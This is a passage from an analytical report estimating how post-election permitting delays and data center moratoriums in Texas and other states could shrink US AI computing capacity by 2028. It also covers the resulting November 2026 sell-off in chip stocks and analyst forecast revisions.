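| 6 months | 9 GW | 14% | 1.7 months |
| 12 months | 18 GW | 29% | 3.5 months |

The number of chips affected depends on how much power each one needs. If a chip and its share of the servers, networking and cooling need 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt can run 500,000 chips, and a six-month delay in Texas would leave 4.5 million chips without a place to run at the end of 2028. At 3 kilowatts each, the number would be 3 million.

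The table probably overstates the effect of any delay, because some Texas projects already have their permits, including the gas plants the state approved in mid-November. If only half of the Texas capacity slipped by six months, the shortfall would be 4.5 gigawatts instead of 9.

The estimate could instead be too low, because it assumes that capacity opens at a steady pace through the year. A six-month delay would push capacity due in the last six months of the year into the next year. If developers planned to open two-thirds of the year's capacity in those months, the delay would remove 12 gigawatts from the year's total.

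Delays in other states would add to the shortfall. If all 30 gigawatts in SemiAnalysis's more restrictive scenario were six months late, the country would be 15 gigawatts short at the end of 2028, equal to almost three months of national additions. If the 5.7 gigawatts in the milder scenario were that late, the shortfall would equal a little over two weeks of additions.

A year-end total can also miss delays. If a campus due in October 2027 opens in April 2028, the total at the end of 2028 is unaffected, but the customer has gone without the campus for six months. The shortfall closes only if later projects stay on schedule. If developers in Texas also open their 2029 projects six months late, the state will remain six months behind.

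### What happened to technology stocks in November

On November 4, the day after the election, the Dow rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm in 44 years. But Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, reported that the power company Vistra fell 14% that day and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell 13% on fears of moratoriums.

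The rest of the sector followed on November 5, when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, closed down 12.25% (International Business Times, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*, 2026). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent high.

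The losses also had explanations other than permits. Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11% after weaker technology earnings, oil prices rebounded, and Asian markets had already dropped overnight. Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026) described the losses as the latest "autumn reckoning" for the AI sector, so investors had been selling before the election. The November 4 falls are better evidence of a link to moratoriums because Vistra and Vertiv lost value while most of the market rose.

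Chip companies' shares fell more than those of the companies that buy from them. In midday trading on November 5, Micron and AMD were down about 14%, compared with 3.4% for Meta and 2.8% for Microsoft. This makes sense because if a data center opens six months late, its owner may buy the chips six months late but can keep selling services from the data centers it already has. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that rents computing power to the hyperscalers, was down 9%. Gioino noted that a permitting slowdown in Texas would hurt companies like CoreWeave before it reached the hyperscalers.

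A small change in the growth investors expect several years ahead can move a share price a lot, especially when the price already reflects continued growth. A 12% fall in chip stocks therefore doesn't mean investors expected 12% less capacity.

### What executives and analysts expected after the election

Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said at a Wall Street Journal conference on November 4 that building data centers in the United States was "going to be harder". She added that every hyperscaler was now considering whether it needed to build abroad, and called it wise to hedge such large investments (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Her remarks are the most direct sign yet that the restrictions could push projects overseas, although she didn't name any project that Meta had moved.

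Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst at Yorkville Ives, told investors that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers would now disappear from the schedule. He thought that up to 20% could face a much longer regulatory process. Of 1,000 planned centers, that would be at least 100 cancelled and up to 200 slowed. He counted facilities, not gigawatts, so his estimate can't be compared directly with SemiAnalysis's figures.

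The Swiss bank UBS considered about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 to be at risk of a pause, according to *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing* (Sean, 2026), a post on a market newsletter. If UBS used a forecast as large as SemiAnalysis's, that would be almost 19 gigawatts, close to the 18 gigawatts planned for Texas. Like SemiAnalysis's scenarios, the figure describes how much capacity a pause could affect, not how much it would delay.

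UBS was less pessimistic before the election. 新浪财经's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆* (2026) reported that in August the bank thought construction was unlikely to stop, but that local objections and tighter state reviews would force the industry to change how it built. The November estimate is consistent with this, since construction can continue nationwide while a third of the next year's projects wait for permits.

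Nomura, a Japanese bank, similarly warned that projects planned for 2028 were more exposed to approval delays than the 2027 buildout.

### Why SemiAnalysis cut its chip forecast

SemiAnalysis published the most detailed revision on November 13, 11 days after its previous update. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, a newsletter summary by 456X Semi-AI (2026), reported that the firm had cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2027 by 19%, to $627 billion. EconoTimes reported that the firm had cut its 2028 forecast by 28%, to $758 billion.

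SemiAnalysis gave three reasons and ranked the US election last. The leading AI companies' revenue had grown more slowly in the third quarter, so the firm lowered its estimate of how much computing power they could afford. Lenders and shareholders had also become more cautious about AI infrastructure, especially projects without a hyperscaler as a customer.

SemiAnalysis now expects 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028 to be late because of the election. The 5.7 gigawatts in its milder election scenario are instead the capacity due in 2028 in states that might pause, whether or not a pause would affect it.

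If SemiAnalysis's earlier forecasts were spread evenly over each year, the United States would have added about 50 gigawatts in those twelve months. The delay affects 5.8 gigawatts, or about 12% of that. If it lasts six months or less, all of the delayed capacity could still open before the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis expected further regulatory delays to reduce the capacity available in 2028 as well, but neither summary says by how much.

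The dates suggest that state permits matter more here than local bans. The firm had already counted the capacity that local moratoriums would delay, and the new estimate followed an election that mainly changed who would control state permits. But voters also approved dozens of local measures on November 3, and the summaries don't separate the effect of those measures from that of state permits.

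The causes can also reinforce each other. A lender who doesn't know when a Texas project will get its permit may charge more interest or refuse the loan, and a tracker might then list the project as a financing failure. Conversely, a developer who has lost its financing may prefer to blame the state. SemiAnalysis's ranking is probably right for chip spending as a whole, since a US permit delay can't explain lower demand worldwide through 2030, but it is less informative about any one project.

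SemiAnalysis's earlier numbers allow a rough estimate of the chip spending that a late data center postpones. Before the cut, the firm expected about $770 billion of spending on AI chips in 2027 and 50 gigawatts of new data centers worldwide, or about $15 billion of chips per gigawatt. At that rate, the 9 gigawatts in the Texas example would need almost $140 billion of chips. The real figure could be lower, because companies also put new chips in existing buildings.

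### Are the companies spending less?

The hyperscalers were still spending heavily in early December. Palihapitiya (2026) wrote in *How Will the Midterms Affect the U.S. Data Center Buildout?* that the four largest would spend more on capital projects in 2026 than the country spent building the entire Interstate Highway System. He also attributed about a third of US economic growth in 2026 to AI investment.

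Ives still expected spending by the large technology companies to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, but he moved the expected peak in its growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. The latest consensus forecast for 2028 that the research firm Bernstein cited, about $1.6 trillion, may be out of date. According to 456X Semi-AI, Bernstein's own chip forecasts predated the election.

These budgets show that the companies want the capacity, but not that they will get it on time in the United States. A hyperscaler that can't build in Texas may spend the money on a campus in another state or country, or pay more for sites that already have permits. If scarce permits raise the price of land and leases, it could also spend more than planned and still get less capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that companies had signed slightly under $1 trillion in binding data center leases in 2026. Such leases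 are expensive for a tenant to leave, but they don't oblige a state to issue a permit.

### Capacity in 2029 and later

The local bans could have more effect after 2028. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it can take more than four years to open a data center after buying the land, so a developer's decision to avoid a county in 2026 may not reduce capacity until 2030.

Forecasts for those years also depend more on demand. In its November update, SemiAnalysis expected spending on AI chips to grow by only 5% in 2029 and then by 16% in 2030. If companies want less new capacity than they had planned, they will need fewer sites in the places that still accept data centers, and the bans will constrain them less. If demand recovers faster, suitable sites could become scarce.

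Construction planning had not slowed by December. Morales reported that the Dodge Momentum Index, a measure of planned nonresidential building, was up nearly 26% from a year earlier, mostly because of data centers. Many of these projects won't be built, but the increase suggests that the bans hadn't made developers give up on new US sites.

### What a delay would mean for AI progress

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect more computing power to make AI cheaper and more capable and to speed up the development of new models. A delay should therefore slow progress somewhat, but there doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much.

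If every Texas project due in 2028 were six months late, the United States would reach its planned end-of-2028 capacity in late February 2029, assuming it kept adding 5.2 gigawatts a month. If progress depended only on total US computing power, AI development would be less than two months behind schedule.

The effect could be smaller, because companies can decide how to use the chips they have. An AI company short of capacity could prioritize training its next model and make customers wait longer or charge them more. It could also rent capacity abroad or improve its software to get more from the same chips.

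A single company could be delayed much longer than the national average. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large campuses under construction in Texas that still need permits for much of their power. If one of them had planned to train a model at a campus that opened six months late, and couldn't find enough chips elsewhere, the model could be six months late too. A competitor whose new campus was in another state might not be delayed.
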